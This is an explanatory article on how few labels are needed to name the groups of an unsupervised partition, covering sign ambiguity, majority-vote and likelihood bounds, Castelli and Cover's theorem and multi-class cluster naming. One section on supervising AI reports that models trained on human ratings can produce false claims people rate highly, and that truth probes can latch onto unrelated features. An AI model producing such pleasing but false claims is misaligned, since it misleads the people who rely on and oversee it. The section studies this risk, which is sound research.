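# How few ground-truth labels are needed to orient an unsupervised labeling

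## What unlabeled data leaves undecided

After a program has sorted examples into groups without using labels, orienting the labeling means deciding which class name belongs to which group. The problem comes up in semi-supervised learning, which combines a few labeled examples with many unlabeled ones, and more recently in research on language models.

Suppose a program sorts 1,000 statements, half of them true, into two unlabeled piles, with every true statement in one and every false statement in the other. Without other information, anyone who wants to know which pile holds the true statements has to guess. One guess gets all 1,000 statements right and the other gets all of them wrong, so the expected error rate is one half, the same as guessing on each statement separately. Sorting another million unlabeled statements would not improve the odds of picking the right pile.

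The unnamed division into piles is a *partition*. *Orientation* is the decision about which class name belongs to which group of a fixed partition. An *anchor label* is a known answer for one example that serves to attach names to the groups. With two classes the difficulty is a *sign ambiguity*: a labeling and its exact reverse fit the unlabeled data equally well. (People usually code the two classes as +1 and −1, so reversing a labeling multiplies it by −1.)

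Real partitions contain mistakes. The *agreement rate*, *a*, is the share of examples on which a correctly oriented partition matches the true labels. If the two names are swapped, the match drops to 1 − *a*. Choosing the orientation by coin flip therefore gives an expected error of ½(1 − *a*) + ½*a* = ½, whatever the value of *a*. Until it is oriented, a partition that is 99% right is no better on average than one that is 60% right. The better partition has a wider gap between its two possible error rates, which are 1% and 99% rather than 40% and 60%.

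The data also limits *a*. If some examples could have come from either class, every rule will misclassify some of them. The *Bayes error*, written *R\**, is the lowest error rate any classifier can reach on a given distribution, so *a* cannot exceed 1 − *R\**.

### Why more data does not supply the names

A mixture model makes the reason visible. In such a model each class generates examples from its own distribution, and producing one example takes two draws, first of a class and then of an example from that class's distribution. Write *f*₁ and *f*₂ for the two distributions and η for the chance of drawing class 1. A person who never sees the classes observes only the blend:

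*p*(*x*) = η*f*₁(*x*) + (1 − η)*f*₂(*x*)

In a two-class mixture, the probability of each data point is a sum of two terms, each a class's weight times its distribution. Swapping the class names, with each weight kept with its distribution, only changes the order of the terms, so any unlabeled dataset, however large, is equally probable under either naming. Outside knowledge can determine which naming is right. For example, someone who knows that seven statements in ten are true can label the larger class "true", but that fact then serves the same purpose as an anchor label.

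The simplest worked case comes from *Can semi-supervised learning use all the data effectively?* (Țifrea, Yüce and colleagues, 2023). Two equally common classes form round Gaussian clouds of unit variance, one centered on a point β and the other on −β. The best classifier assigns each example to the class with the nearer center. If each center lies one unit from the midpoint, this classifier errs on about 16% of examples, which is the Bayes error. The unlabeled data have covariance matrix *I* + ββᵀ, where *I* is the identity matrix, and replacing β with −β leaves this matrix unchanged. Its leading eigenvector gives the line through the centers but not which class lies at which end. So even with unlimited unlabeled data, a learner is left with two candidate classifiers, one with about 16% error and the other with about 84%.

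Sinha and Belkin, in *The Value of Labeled and Unlabeled Examples when the Model is Imperfect*, call a two-class mixture identifiable if the distribution of the unlabeled data uniquely determines the parameters of each component. The parameters can be unique only up to the names of the classes, because swapping the names leaves the data unchanged. Statisticians call this label swapping. According to *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables* (2008), at least *r*! settings of the parameters produce the same data when there are *r* hidden classes. That is at least 2 settings for two classes, 6 for three and more than 3.6 million for ten.

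Statisticians have mostly not minded that unlabeled data leaves the names of the components undecided. The same work describes identifiability up to a permutation of the names as largely enough for practical use, at least for maximum-likelihood estimation. *Introduction to finite mixtures* (2017) goes further and argues that invariance under relabeling is best not thought of as a failure of identifiability. On that view, the object worth estimating is the unordered collection of components with their weights. That is enough for a biologist who wants the average sizes of two subspecies of beetle and the share of each in a population. But a classifier has to output the names, and swapping them when there are two classes turns a 1% error rate into 99%.

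Even identifying everything except the names is a strong requirement. *Introduction to finite mixtures* notes that mixtures of normal distributions meet it but mixtures of binomials in general do not. For example, suppose half the coins in a bag land heads 20% of the time and the other half 80%, and each coin is tossed once. On average, half the tosses come up heads. A bag split evenly between 40% and 60% coins gives the same result, so no number of single tosses can distinguish the two bags.

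Even when clumps in the data are plainly visible, unlabeled data can leave open which examples belong together, as well as what to call the groups. This failure matters more for classification. *Identifiability of Nonparametric Mixture Models and Bayes Optimal Clustering* (2018) considers data that form three Gaussian clumps. The distribution has only one description as a mixture of three Gaussians. But it has three equally valid descriptions as a mixture of two components with less regular shapes, because any one of the clumps can stand alone while the other two merge.

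### The two-stage procedure

Much of the theory about small numbers of labels concerns a two-stage procedure that finds a partition from unlabeled data, then uses labels to name its groups. Țifrea and colleagues call algorithms of this form "UL+", where UL stands for unsupervised learning. In their two-cloud setting, the unsupervised stage returns an eigenvector and its negation, one of which estimates β. The labeling stage multiplies each labeled example by its label, +1 or −1, and averages the results to get a rough estimate of the direction from the midpoint toward the +1 center. It keeps the eigenvector if it points within 90 degrees of that direction and uses the negation otherwise. The labeled average can be a poor estimate of β and still give the correct sign, because it only has to lie in the correct half of the space.

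*Sample Complexity of Nonparametric Semi-Supervised Learning* (Dan, Leqi and colleagues, 2018) covers the case of any number of classes. A mixture model learned from unlabeled data divides the space into regions, and each new example gets the number of the region it falls in. The paper calls this number an "uninformative index" because region 3, for example, might be cats or trucks. Naming the regions means learning a permutation that pairs each class with one region. The finished classifier finds an example's region, then looks up the class paired with it.

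Seeger (2009), in *A Taxonomy for Semi-Supervised Learning Methods*, treats the procedure as a baseline that any serious semi-supervised method ought to beat. He grants that the labeling stage is necessary, because even with endless unlabeled data the assignment of classes to names "remains completely open". He objects to the clustering stage before it, since the clusters may contradict the labels, and he says the clustering should change when they do. Castelli and Cover's classic theorem on how fast labels settle the names assumes that unsupervised learning recovers the true class distributions exactly, which Seeger finds fairly unrealistic. Dan and colleagues instead allow the learned regions to differ from the true ones, so the fit between the two becomes something to measure.

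### Three different jobs for a label

Labels can *orient* a fixed partition. They can also *select* between partitions that group the examples differently, or *refine* a partition by moving its boundary. Orientation is by far the smallest of these jobs. A two-class partition has two possible orientations, so the missing information is one bit. (A bit is an amount of information and should not be read as a number of labels: an anchor label on an example that the partition has misplaced points the wrong way.)

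The three clumps show that a label can orient partitions without helping to select one. Call the clumps A, B and C, and suppose that each contains only true statements or only false ones. The candidate partitions are A against the rest, B against the rest and C against the rest. Each can be oriented two ways, so there are six possible labelings, or about 2.6 bits. If someone checks one statement from A and finds it true, that label orients all three partitions, since the group containing A must be the true one in each, but it eliminates none of them. The statements in B could still be true or false, and a hundred more labels from A would not settle which. A label from B would eliminate at least one partition, so whether more labels help select a partition depends on which clumps they come from.

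*Semi-Supervised Learning and Improved Generalization* (Mey and Loog, 2020) reviews a framework by Balcan and Blum for selecting among classification rules. A researcher first states what makes a rule compatible with the unlabeled data, for instance that its boundary should run through sparsely populated regions. The researcher then discards incompatible rules using the unlabeled examples, and uses labels to choose among the rest. The gain depends on how many rules the unlabeled data eliminate. If the notion of compatibility is wrong for the problem, the good rules are discarded too, and labels cannot recover them.

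Refinement is needed when the partition is roughly right but its boundary is misplaced. Sinha and Belkin study classes that nearly, but not exactly, fit the shape the model assumes. Once labels have named the two regions of the best-fitting model, the error exceeds the Bayes error by an amount on the order of the misfit. Past a certain point, more unlabeled data do not close that gap, because they only make the estimate of the wrong model more precise. More labels do close it if the learner stops relying on the model and estimates the boundary directly, but the error then falls much more slowly with each label. A procedure that uses labels only for orientation cannot make this correction, which is why Țifrea and colleagues call UL+ algorithms "wasteful". With a finite unlabeled sample and unlimited labels, the error of such an algorithm at best equals that of the correctly oriented unsupervised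 partition.

Selecting a partition and refining one overlap, because moving a boundary far enough produces a different partition. Methods can also do both in practice. Self-training, a common semi-supervised technique, uses labels both to learn the boundary and to decide which side gets which label, so when it succeeds with few labels, we can't tell from that result alone which purpose they served.

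Mey and Loog state the basic argument: if each cluster corresponds to one class only, labels are needed only to identify which cluster is which. Much of the confusion about "a few labels" comes from dropping that condition. Evidence that a few labels can name the groups of a correct partition then becomes a claim that a few labels can make sure the partition is correct. The labeling stage does not expose this mistake. Suppose the groups have nothing to do with the classes, so that *a* is one half, and someone orients them by majority vote over three anchor labels. At least two of the three labels must favor the same orientation, so the vote always produces a result, even though the resulting labeling is no better than chance.

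### Why this matters for supervising AI systems

Developers train language models largely on human judgments, which become unreliable when questions are too hard for people. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) notes that a model trained this way can imitate human mistakes, or produce false claims that people would rate highly. *Unsupervised elicitation* means getting a language model's best answers to a task without external labels for that task. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) tested it on picking which of two blog posts a man wrote, a task people do poorly. Human annotators reached about 60% accuracy. Training on labels drawn from the model itself led to 80%, as good as training on the correct answers.

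Because of the sign ambiguity, some outside answer is still needed. The ambiguity affects truth probes, which are simple classifiers that read a true-or-false judgment from a model's internal activations. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) introduced a training objective for these probes in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. The objective does not specify which side means "yes", and they scored each probe by the better of its two readings. One bit from a human could resolve the sign, but it would not ensure that the probe has found knowledge rather than some other feature. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* proves that arbitrary features, not only knowledge, can satisfy the objective's consistency conditions.

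Canavan and colleagues tested methods on political statements, each with one label for factual correctness and another, uncorrelated label for political stance. Most of the methods picked up political stance even when the prompt asked about correctness. Among the fully unsupervised probes, the failures came from finding the wrong partition rather than from orienting it wrongly, because the evaluation already gave each of those probes its better direction.

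Wen and colleagues constructed a more extreme example, in which a reader prefers any poem that mentions the sun. They asked a model which of two poems was better, and their method matched the reader's preference no more often than chance, because the model's concept of a good poem has nothing to do with the sun. Labels would have had to convey the preference itself, not just which of the model's two groups to call "better".

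So the number of human labels matters less than what they are used for. If people only orient a partition, they contribute one bit, which can come from questions whose answers they are sure of, as long as the same partition also separates true from false on the hard questions. If their labels select the partition, their judgment affects the content of the answers. One candidate may be the labeling that marks as true whatever people would judge true, including their mistakes, and human labels will fit that candidate at least as well as they fit the truth.

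## How many labels fix the sign when there are two classes

After an unsupervised method has split 1,000 statements into two groups, someone can check whether a few of them are true and use the answers to decide which group to call "true". Each true statement counts as one vote for its own group, and each false statement counts as one vote for the other group. The simplest rule is to call the group with more votes "true".

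### The majority-vote calculation

Suppose someone draws *n* anchors at random and labels them all correctly. (Wrong labels would lower each vote's chance of being right.) The partition puts a randomly drawn statement in the right group with probability *a*, so each vote favors the correct orientation with probability *a*, independently of the others. If *n* is odd, the majority picks the wrong sign whenever at least (*n* + 1)/2 votes are wrong. The binomial distribution gives the chance of that:

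P(wrong sign) = Σ C(*n*, *k*) (1 − *a*)^*k* *a*^(*n* − *k*), summed from *k* = (*n* + 1)/2 to *n*

Here *k* is the number of wrong votes and C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose them from the *n* votes. With *a* = 0.9, a single anchor gives the wrong sign 10% of the time. Three anchors give it only 2.8% of the time, because at least two of them would have to be among the partition's mistakes.

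A simple bound shows how fast this chance shrinks. Any particular sequence of votes with *k* wrong ones has probability (1 − *a*)^*k* *a*^(*n* − *k*). If *a* is above one half and at least half the votes are wrong, that probability is at most (*a*(1 − *a*))^(*n*/2), its value for an even split, because each further wrong vote replaces a factor of *a* with the smaller factor 1 − *a*. There are 2ⁿ possible sequences, so:

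P(wrong sign) ≤ 2ⁿ (*a*(1 − *a*))^(*n*/2) = (2√(*a*(1 − *a*)))ⁿ

Only half of the sequences have a wrong majority, so the true chance is at most half of this bound. Each extra anchor multiplies the bound by 0.6 when *a* = 0.9 and by 0.995 when *a* = 0.55. At *a* = ½ the factor is 1, so more votes don't help.

The table gives the smallest odd number of anchors that reaches each confidence level and the number that the bound requires.

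| Agreement rate *a* | 95% confidence, exact | 99% confidence, exact | 95%, from the bound | 99%, from the bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 10 |
| 0.75 | 9 | 19 | 21 | 33 |
| 0.6 | 67 | 133 | 147 | 226 |
| 0.55 | 269 | 539 | 597 | 917 |

An even number of anchors does no better than the odd number just below it, because the extra vote can change the result only by turning a one-vote majority into a tie.

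Going from *a* = 0.6 to *a* = 0.55 halves the partition's lead over chance and roughly quadruples the number of anchors. To see why, note that 4*a*(1 − *a*) = 1 − 4(*a* − ½)². The bound is therefore never more than exp(−2*n*(*a* − ½)²), and to push the chance of a wrong sign below δ it is enough to have

*n* = ln(1/δ) / (2(*a* − ½)²)

Li and Yang (2026), in *Recalibrating Many Questions with Few Labels*, consider yes/no questions whose answer is "yes" either a quarter or three quarters of the time. They show that the majority of *n* labels points to the wrong rate with probability at most e^(−*n*/8), which is the expression above with *a* = ¾.

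These formulas do not depend on the size of the dataset. Nine random anchors orient a partition with *a* = 0.75 at 95% confidence whether it covers a thousand statements or a billion, because a randomly drawn statement is equally likely to be correctly placed in either case.

Labeling statements one at a time, and stopping once one orientation is far enough ahead, takes even fewer labels. If the two orientations start out equally likely, a lead of *k* votes gives odds of (*a*/(1 − *a*))^*k* to 1 in favor of the leading one, regardless of the total number of votes. With *a* = 0.75, a lead of three gives odds of 27 to 1. Stopping at that lead picks the wrong sign about 3.6% of the time and takes between five and six labels on average instead of nine. With *a* = 0.6, stopping at a lead of eight gives a similar error rate and takes 37 labels on average instead of 67. If *a* is known only to be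 at least 0.6, stopping at a lead of eight keeps the error rate no higher than it is at *a* = 0.6, because a better partition makes a false lead of that size rarer.

The sign also matters less when it is hard to determine. A wrong sign turns an error rate of 1 − *a* into *a*, so the expected error after the vote is

(1 − *a*) + (2*a* − 1) × P(wrong sign)

At *a* = 0.55, a wrong sign raises the error rate from 45% to 55%, so preventing it is hardly worth 269 labels. The expected loss is greatest when the partition is good enough for the sign to matter but the vote is still unreliable. With 100 anchors, it peaks near *a* = 0.54, at about 1.7 percentage points. More generally, Mey and Loog point out that for any fixed *a* above one half, the chance of a wrong sign falls exponentially with *n*, but if *a* may be arbitrarily close to one half, the guaranteed bound on the loss from naming clusters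 falls only as 1/√*n*.

### Castelli and Cover's theorem

Majority vote counts a statement near the boundary between the groups as much as one deep inside its group. Someone who knows how the two classes are distributed can weight the votes differently. Castelli and Cover (1995), in *On the exponential value of labeled samples*, worked out how well the best weighting performs.

They assume an identifiable mixture η*f*₁(*x*) + (1 − η)*f*₂(*x*) and unlimited unlabeled data. The learner then knows both distributions and the weight η exactly, and lacks only the names, with the two possible namings equally likely at the start. Mey and Loog call this setting "quite restrictive", and it is the most favorable one for orientation, because the partition is already as good as any partition can be (*a* = 1 − *R\**). The error rate on a new example is then:

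- with no labels, ½
- with one label, 2*R\**(1 − *R\**)
- with *n* labels, *R\** + exp(−α*n* + o(*n*)), where α = −log(2√(η(1 − η)) ∫√(*f*₁(*x*)*f*₂(*x*)) d*x*)

Given one labeled example, the learner works out which component more probably produced it and gives that component the example's label. This is a mistake only if the example came from the less probable component, which happens with probability *R\**, the Bayes error. The error rate on new examples is *R\** if the naming is right and 1 − *R\** if it is wrong, so the expected error is (1 − *R\**)*R\** + *R\**(1 − *R\**) = 2*R\**(1 − *R\**), which is less than twice the Bayes error. When the Bayes error is small, a single label therefore removes most of the gap between guessing and the best possible rule. If *R\** is 1%, for example, the error rate falls from 50% to just under 2%.

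With more labels, the best rule is a likelihood-ratio test, which compares how probable the observed data are under two hypotheses, here the two namings. Call the components A, with weight η and distribution *f*₁, and B, with weight 1 − η and distribution *f*₂. If A holds the true statements, the probability density of drawing statement *x* and finding it true is η*f*₁(*x*). If B holds them, it is (1 − η)*f*₂(*x*). For a false statement, the two expressions are swapped. The learner multiplies these values over all the anchors and picks the naming with the larger product. When both namings are equally likely beforehand, no other rule has a lower chance of error.

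Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and the test becomes a vote in which each anchor has weight |log(η*f*₁(*x*) / ((1 − η)*f*₂(*x*)))|. An anchor that is equally likely to have come from either component has weight zero.

The formula for α comes from bounding the chance that this test picks the wrong naming. Let *P* and *Q* be the probabilities of the whole set of anchors under the two namings. The test errs with probability ½ Σ min(*P*, *Q*), where the sum runs over every possible set of anchors, and min(*P*, *Q*) is never more than √(*PQ*). Because the anchors are independent, the sum of √(*PQ*) is a product of *n* identical factors. Each factor equals ∫√(η*f*₁(*x*)(1 − η)*f*₂(*x*)) d*x* when the anchor is true, plus the same amount when it is false. This sum is the expression inside the logarithm, so the chance of a wrong sign is at most ½e^(−α*n*).

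In that expression, the integral ∫√(*f*₁*f*₂), called the Bhattacharyya coefficient, measures how much the classes overlap. It is 1 if the two distributions are identical and 0 if they have no values in common. When it is 0, α is infinite and one label settles the sign. The factor 2√(η(1 − η)) is 1 when the classes are equally common and smaller otherwise, so unequal classes make α larger, because the labels then carry information through their frequency as well as their position. For example, if component A makes up 90% of the data and most anchors turn out to be true, A is probably the true one. The term o(*n*) is a correction that grows more slowly than *n*. It affects small samples a good deal but does not change the long-run rate.

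The majority-vote bound is a special case of the same formula. Suppose the learner uses only the group each anchor falls in, and the classes are equally common. In the simplest case, both groups have the same error rate, and the two class distributions are Bernoulli with probabilities *a* and 1 − *a*. Their Bhattacharyya coefficient is 2√(*a*(1 − *a*)).

### An example with two Gaussians

For the two equally common Gaussian clouds described earlier, in one dimension with variance 1 and centers at +1 and −1, the best boundary is at zero and the Bayes error is about 0.159. Guessing which cloud gets which name gives an error rate of 0.5. One label lowers it to 2 × 0.159 × 0.841, or about 0.267.

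The overlap integral for two unit-variance Gaussians with centers *D* apart is e^(−*D*²/8). Here *D* = 2 and η = ½, so the expression inside the logarithm is e^(−½) and α = ½.

In this example, the likelihood-ratio test depends only on the sign of a sum. With the classes coded as +1 and −1, each anchor's position is multiplied by its label, and the products are added. If the sum is positive, the test takes the upper group to be the +1 class. An anchor at 2.5 counts 25 times as much as one at 0.1. Each product is a draw from a Gaussian with mean 1 and variance 1, so the sum of *n* products has mean *n* and standard deviation √*n*, and it is negative with probability Φ(−√*n*), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal.

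| Labels | Wrong sign, majority vote | Wrong sign, likelihood rule | Expected error, majority vote | Expected error, likelihood rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 15.9% | 26.7% | 26.7% |
| 3 | 6.8% | 4.2% | 20.5% | 18.7% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 1.3% | 18.0% | 16.7% |
| 7 | 1.5% | 0.4% | 16.9% | 16.1% |
| 9 | 0.7% | 0.1% | 16.4% | 16.0% |

With one label, majority vote and the likelihood rule give the same answer because there is no other vote to weigh it against. With five labels, the likelihood rule gets the sign wrong about 1.3% of the time, compared with 3.1% for majority vote. In the long run, each additional label multiplies the error rate by e^(−0.31) under majority vote and by e^(−0.5) under the likelihood rule, so majority vote needs about 1.6 times as many labels to reach the same very high confidence.

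The choice of rule has little effect on the final error rate here, though. With five labels, the two rules' error rates differ by 1.3 percentage points, and both are close to 15.9%, the minimum possible with any number of labels. Majority vote also requires less knowledge, since it uses only the groups, while the likelihood rule requires the shape of both distributions.

The example also shows that α alone is a poor guide to small samples. Using e^(−α*n*) as the chance of a wrong sign gives 8.2% at five labels, over six times the true figure. The difference is the o(*n*) term, which here comes mostly from dividing by √(2π*n*). The theorem describes how the error falls as labels accumulate, but checking whether five labels are enough requires the exact calculation.

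### When the class proportions are unknown

A year later, in *The relative value of labeled and unlabeled samples in pattern recognition* (1996), Castelli and Cover drop the assumption that the learner knows the mixing weight η and consider two versions of the problem.

In one version the learner knows both distributions and which class each belongs to, and has only η left to estimate. Labeled and unlabeled examples then both provide information about η, which can be measured as Fisher information, or how precisely an observation helps determine an unknown quantity. Zhu (2020), in *Semi-Supervised Learning*, goes through the original paper's example, in which one class has density 2*x* on the interval from 0 to 1, the other has density 2(1 − *x*), and the classes are equally common. A labeled example carries Fisher information of 4 about η, and an unlabeled one carries 4/3. One labeled example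 is therefore as informative as three unlabeled ones, which is a useful advantage but far from an exponential one.

In the other version the learner knows the two distributions but neither η nor which class is which. Sinha and Belkin restate the result for *n* labeled and *u* unlabeled examples:

error − *R\** = O(1/*u*) + exp(−α*n* + o(*n*))

The first term is the excess error from estimating η from finite data, and the second is the excess error from possibly having the names backwards. The result requires *u* to grow somewhat faster than *n*³. If α = ½, as in the Gaussian example, and there are a million unlabeled examples, the terms are about equal at 28 labels, ignoring constants and the o(*n*) term. With fewer labels, the excess error comes mainly from the risk of a wrong sign, and with more, it comes mainly from the imprecise estimate of η. A thousand times more unlabeled data would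 raise the number of labels at which the terms are equal by only 14.

This is what researchers mean when they call labeled examples exponentially more valuable than unlabeled ones. The advantage is exponential only when the labels have to supply the class names. If the names are already known, a label is worth a fixed number of unlabeled examples.

Zhu attributes the difference to the mixing weight being continuous and the assignment of classes to components being discrete. There are always other mixing weights very close to the right one, and the closer they are, the more data it takes to tell them apart, so the excess error falls like one over the number of examples. The only alternative to the right assignment is the reversed one, which stays equally far away however much data arrives, so the evidence against it builds up steadily and the chance of choosing it falls exponentially. Zhu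 also proves that labeled and unlabeled data give the same rate of learning in a wide range of models, provided that unlabeled data carry some information about every unknown parameter. That theorem covers only continuous parameters, so it doesn't apply to the sign.

### With a finite amount of unlabeled data

Real learners must estimate the two components and the boundary between them. Ratsaby and Venkatesh (1994), in *The Complexity of Learning from a Mixture of Labeled and Unlabeled Examples*, studied how many unlabeled examples one labeled example is worth, a question Cover had posed. They considered two Gaussian classes in *N* dimensions. When the learner knows that the classes are Gaussian, the error falls roughly like *N*^(3/5)/*u*^(1/5) in the number *u* of unlabeled examples and like e^(−*cn*) in the number *n* of labels, where *c* is a constant that does not depend on *N*. Higher-dimensional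 data therefore requires more unlabeled examples but not more labels. The number of unlabeled examples that one label is worth grows polynomially with the dimension in this case, and exponentially if the learner must estimate the shape of the classes from scratch.

Sinha and Belkin describe a related result by the same researchers. To come within a small margin of the Bayes error with probability 1 − δ, a learner needs on the order of log(1/δ) labels, regardless of the dimension and no matter how small the margin is. Results of this kind omit constants that matter when the numbers are small. For two Gaussians at +1 and −1 with perfectly estimated components, Sinha and Belkin's explicit formula gives 36 labels as sufficient for 95% confidence that the classes are named correctly. The exact calculation above gives five with majority vote and three with the likelihood rule.

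The most detailed finite-sample analysis is the one by Țifrea and colleagues, for two equally common Gaussian clouds in *d* dimensions, centered on β and −β. Let *s* be the length of β, which is half the distance between the centers. As described earlier, their UL+ algorithm finds the line through the centers without labels and uses the average of the anchors, each multiplied by its label, only to decide which end is the +1 class. This is the likelihood rule from the Gaussian example, with an estimated direction in place of the true one. Up to constant and logarithmic factors, and given enough unlabeled data for the line to be roughly right, they bound the excess error by

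e^(−*s*²/2) *d*/(*s*³*u*) + exp(−½*ns*²(1 − *r*)²)

where *r* is proportional to √(*d* log *u* / *u*) and shrinks toward zero as unlabeled data accumulate.

The first term is the error from a slightly tilted boundary. Only unlabeled data reduce it. It grows quickly as the clouds move together, because the unlabeled data then look increasingly like a single round cloud with no visible axis.

The second term is the chance of a wrong sign. If the line is known exactly, *r* = 0 and the term is e^(−*ns*²/2), which matches Castelli and Cover's exponent because α = *s*²/2 for these clouds. A poorly estimated line makes every label less informative, because projecting an anchor onto the wrong direction loses part of the signal.

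The sign stops being the main source of error once the second term falls below the first. The first term shrinks like 1/*u* and the second falls exponentially with *n*, so the number of labels needed grows like (log *u*)/*s*². If we ignore the hidden constants, the terms are equal at about 20 labels with ten dimensions, *s* = 1 and 100,000 unlabeled examples. A hundred times more unlabeled data raises that to about 29. Moving the clouds closer has a larger effect, since reducing *s* to ½ with 100,000 unlabeled examples raises the number to about 58.

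This is consistent with the earlier finding that the number of anchors does not depend on the size of the dataset, because that finding assumes a fixed risk of a wrong sign. For example, a 1% risk requires six labels when *s* = 1, however many unlabeled examples there are. The log *u* condition applies when the risk must fall as fast as the boundary improves with new data. Mey and Loog describe the same condition in terms of how much unlabeled data is needed, citing a result by Philippe Rigollet about voting within clusters. When the clusters come from finite data, the error keeps falling exponentially only if the unlabeled sample grows exponentially with the labeled one.

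Analyses like these assume that unlabeled data eventually reveal the partition. *Asymptotic Bayes risk for Gaussian mixture in a semi-supervised setting* (2019) considers a harder case with as many dimensions as data points, where the direction between the centers never becomes clear. The first labels still reduce the error most, but the analysis counts labels as a fraction of the dataset, so these can number in the thousands when the dataset is large. Once the noise is strong enough to hide the direction between the centers, a learner does about as well with the labeled examples alone as with the unlabeled data added.

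### When labels are plentiful

In UL+, labels beyond the number needed for the sign don't help, because the first term of the error bound does not contain *n*. Țifrea and colleagues compare the algorithm with supervised learning, which ignores the unlabeled data and uses the labeled average as the estimate of β. Its excess error is on the order of e^(−*s*²/2) *d*/(*sn*). Setting this equal to the first term of the UL+ bound shows that supervised learning is better once *n* exceeds about *s*²*u*. With 7,000 unlabeled examples, that threshold is about 1,750 labels when *s* = ½ and about 70 when *s* = 0.1. These figures ignore constants, but they show that a person with weakly separated classes and a hundred labels may do better to discard the partition than to orient it.

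A natural hope is that a cleverer method could use both kinds of data for the boundary and clearly beat both approaches. For these Gaussian clouds, the lower bound by Țifrea and colleagues limits how much there is to gain. They consider every possible semi-supervised algorithm and measure each by its worst expected excess error over all directions of β. Once there are enough labels to settle the sign, the best achievable value is on the order of

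e^(−*s*²/2) × min(*s*, *d*/(*sn* + *s*³*u*))

The *s* inside the minimum covers the case where the signal is too weak to learn anything useful. Otherwise the labeled contribution *sn* and the unlabeled contribution *s*³*u* add up in the denominator. A sum of two positive numbers is at most twice the larger one, so combining the data can improve on the better of the two simple approaches by a constant factor at most. It cannot make the error shrink at a faster rate. An algorithm that merely switches to supervised learning when *s* is below √(*n*/*u*) and to UL+ when it is above already attains the best rate, apart from logarithmic factors, even though it never uses all of its data to find the boundary. (When the signal is too weak to learn from, it returns a trivial classifier.)

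But constant factors can matter a lot in practice, and other methods did better than either simple approach in the same paper's experiments. One takes a weighted average of the supervised and UL+ estimates, choosing the weight that puts unlabeled validation examples farthest from the boundary on average. Țifrea and colleagues tested it on simulated two-dimensional clouds, with 20 labeled and 2,000 unlabeled examples. It had a lower error than both supervised learning and UL+ at every separation they tried. The gain over the better of the two was largest at moderate separations, where neither kind of data was clearly more informative.

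They then tested the methods on ten real two-class datasets, five made from pairs of handwritten digits and five from a public repository. The best linear classifiers on these had error rates from 0.1% to 34%. The weighted average again improved on both simple approaches. So did self-training, in which a classifier trained on the labeled examples labels the rest and a second classifier learns from the result. The lower bound does not strictly apply here, because real data do not form round Gaussian clouds, but the results are consistent with what it implies, that the gains are real but come from better constants.

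The two-stage procedure can fail on sparse data. In *Semi-Supervised Sparse Gaussian Classification*, Azar and Nadler (2024) study high-dimensional Gaussian classes that differ in only a few of their many variables, so the main difficulty is finding those variables. They identify a range of sample sizes in which combining labeled and unlabeled data provably works, while every computationally efficient method that uses only one kind of data fails. The failure result assumes a widely used but unproved conjecture about which statistical problems are computationally hard. In that range, the procedure fails at its first stage because no efficient unsupervised method can find a useful partition for the labels to orient.

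## How many labels match several classes to several clusters

With two clusters, naming one also names the other. *K* clusters can be named in *K*! ways, which is 24 for four clusters and about 3.6 million for ten. The number of labels needed grows far more slowly, because each label can rule out most of the remaining possibilities.

Suppose a program has sorted photographs of ten kinds of animal into ten clusters, with one kind in each cluster. A label for one photograph then names its whole cluster. Labels from nine different clusters name those nine, and the tenth gets the remaining name. In general, matching *K* classes to *K* clusters in this way takes *K* − 1 labels, each from a different cluster. Fewer are never enough, because at least two clusters would have no label and could still swap names.

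### Drawing examples at random

Someone who labels photographs drawn at random will often land in a cluster that already has a name. Working out how long it takes to reach them all is the coupon collector's problem, named after the question of how many packets a person must buy to complete a set when each packet contains one random coupon. If the clusters are equally common and *i* of them are still unseen, the next draw reaches a new one with probability *i*/*K*, which takes *K*/*i* draws on average. The expected number of draws to see every cluster is therefore

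*K*(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*K*)

For ten clusters, this is 29.3 draws on average. Finding the last unseen cluster takes ten of those draws, so inferring its name by elimination reduces the total to 19.3.

| Clusters | One label per cluster, last by elimination | Random draws, last by elimination (average) | Random draws, every cluster seen (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 4.3 | 8.3 |
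| 10 | 9 | 19.3 | 29.3 |
| 100 | 99 | 419 | 519 |

For large *K*, the sum grows like *K* log *K* (logarithms here are natural unless marked otherwise). These are averages. Being 95% sure of naming all ten clusters takes 31 random draws with elimination and 51 without it.

Random drawing takes more labels when the clusters are unequal in size. If two of the ten clusters each hold 1% of the photographs, only one of them can be matched by elimination, so at least one must be drawn, which takes 50 draws on average. Choosing one photograph from each of nine clusters still takes nine labels.

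### Voting in clusters that contain mistakes

Real clusters are impure, so a label can suggest the wrong name for its cluster. Dan and colleagues analyze two ways to name clusters from such labels. The simpler is majority vote, which gives each cluster the most common class among its labeled examples. It fails if any cluster has no labels or a tie for first place, and it can give two clusters the same name.

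With several classes, a separate vote among each cluster's labels decides its class, and every vote must be correct. This is stricter than the two-class vote in the previous section, which pooled all the labels to choose between two namings, so a single label could determine the names of both clusters.

The number of labels needed depends on how clearly the right class leads within each cluster. A cluster's lead is the share of its examples that belong to its proper class minus the share that belong to the most common other class. The smallest lead across the clusters is the gap, Δ. With two equally pure clusters, Δ is 2*a* − 1, where *a* is the agreement rate. If Δ is negative, a wrong class is the most common one in at least one cluster, and adding labels makes the vote more likely to choose it.

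If Δ is positive and every cluster has at least *m* labels, Dan and colleagues prove that all the names are right with probability at least

1 − 2*K*² exp(−2*m*Δ²/9)

Each of the *K* clusters has *K* class shares, and the proof requires the labeled examples to reproduce all *K*² shares to within Δ/3, which is stricter than the vote needs. Under this condition the right class still leads, because the errors in its share and the runner-up's together reduce the gap by at most two thirds. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that a given share is off by more than Δ/3 to 2 exp(−2*m*(Δ/3)²), and adding up the *K*² chances gives the result.

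Labels drawn at random do not spread themselves evenly, so the total has to be large enough for the least-covered cluster to reach *m*. For equally common clusters, the paper derives that the names are right with probability at least 1 − δ whenever the number of labels satisfies

*n* ≥ *K* log(*K*/δ) × (1 + 18/Δ²)

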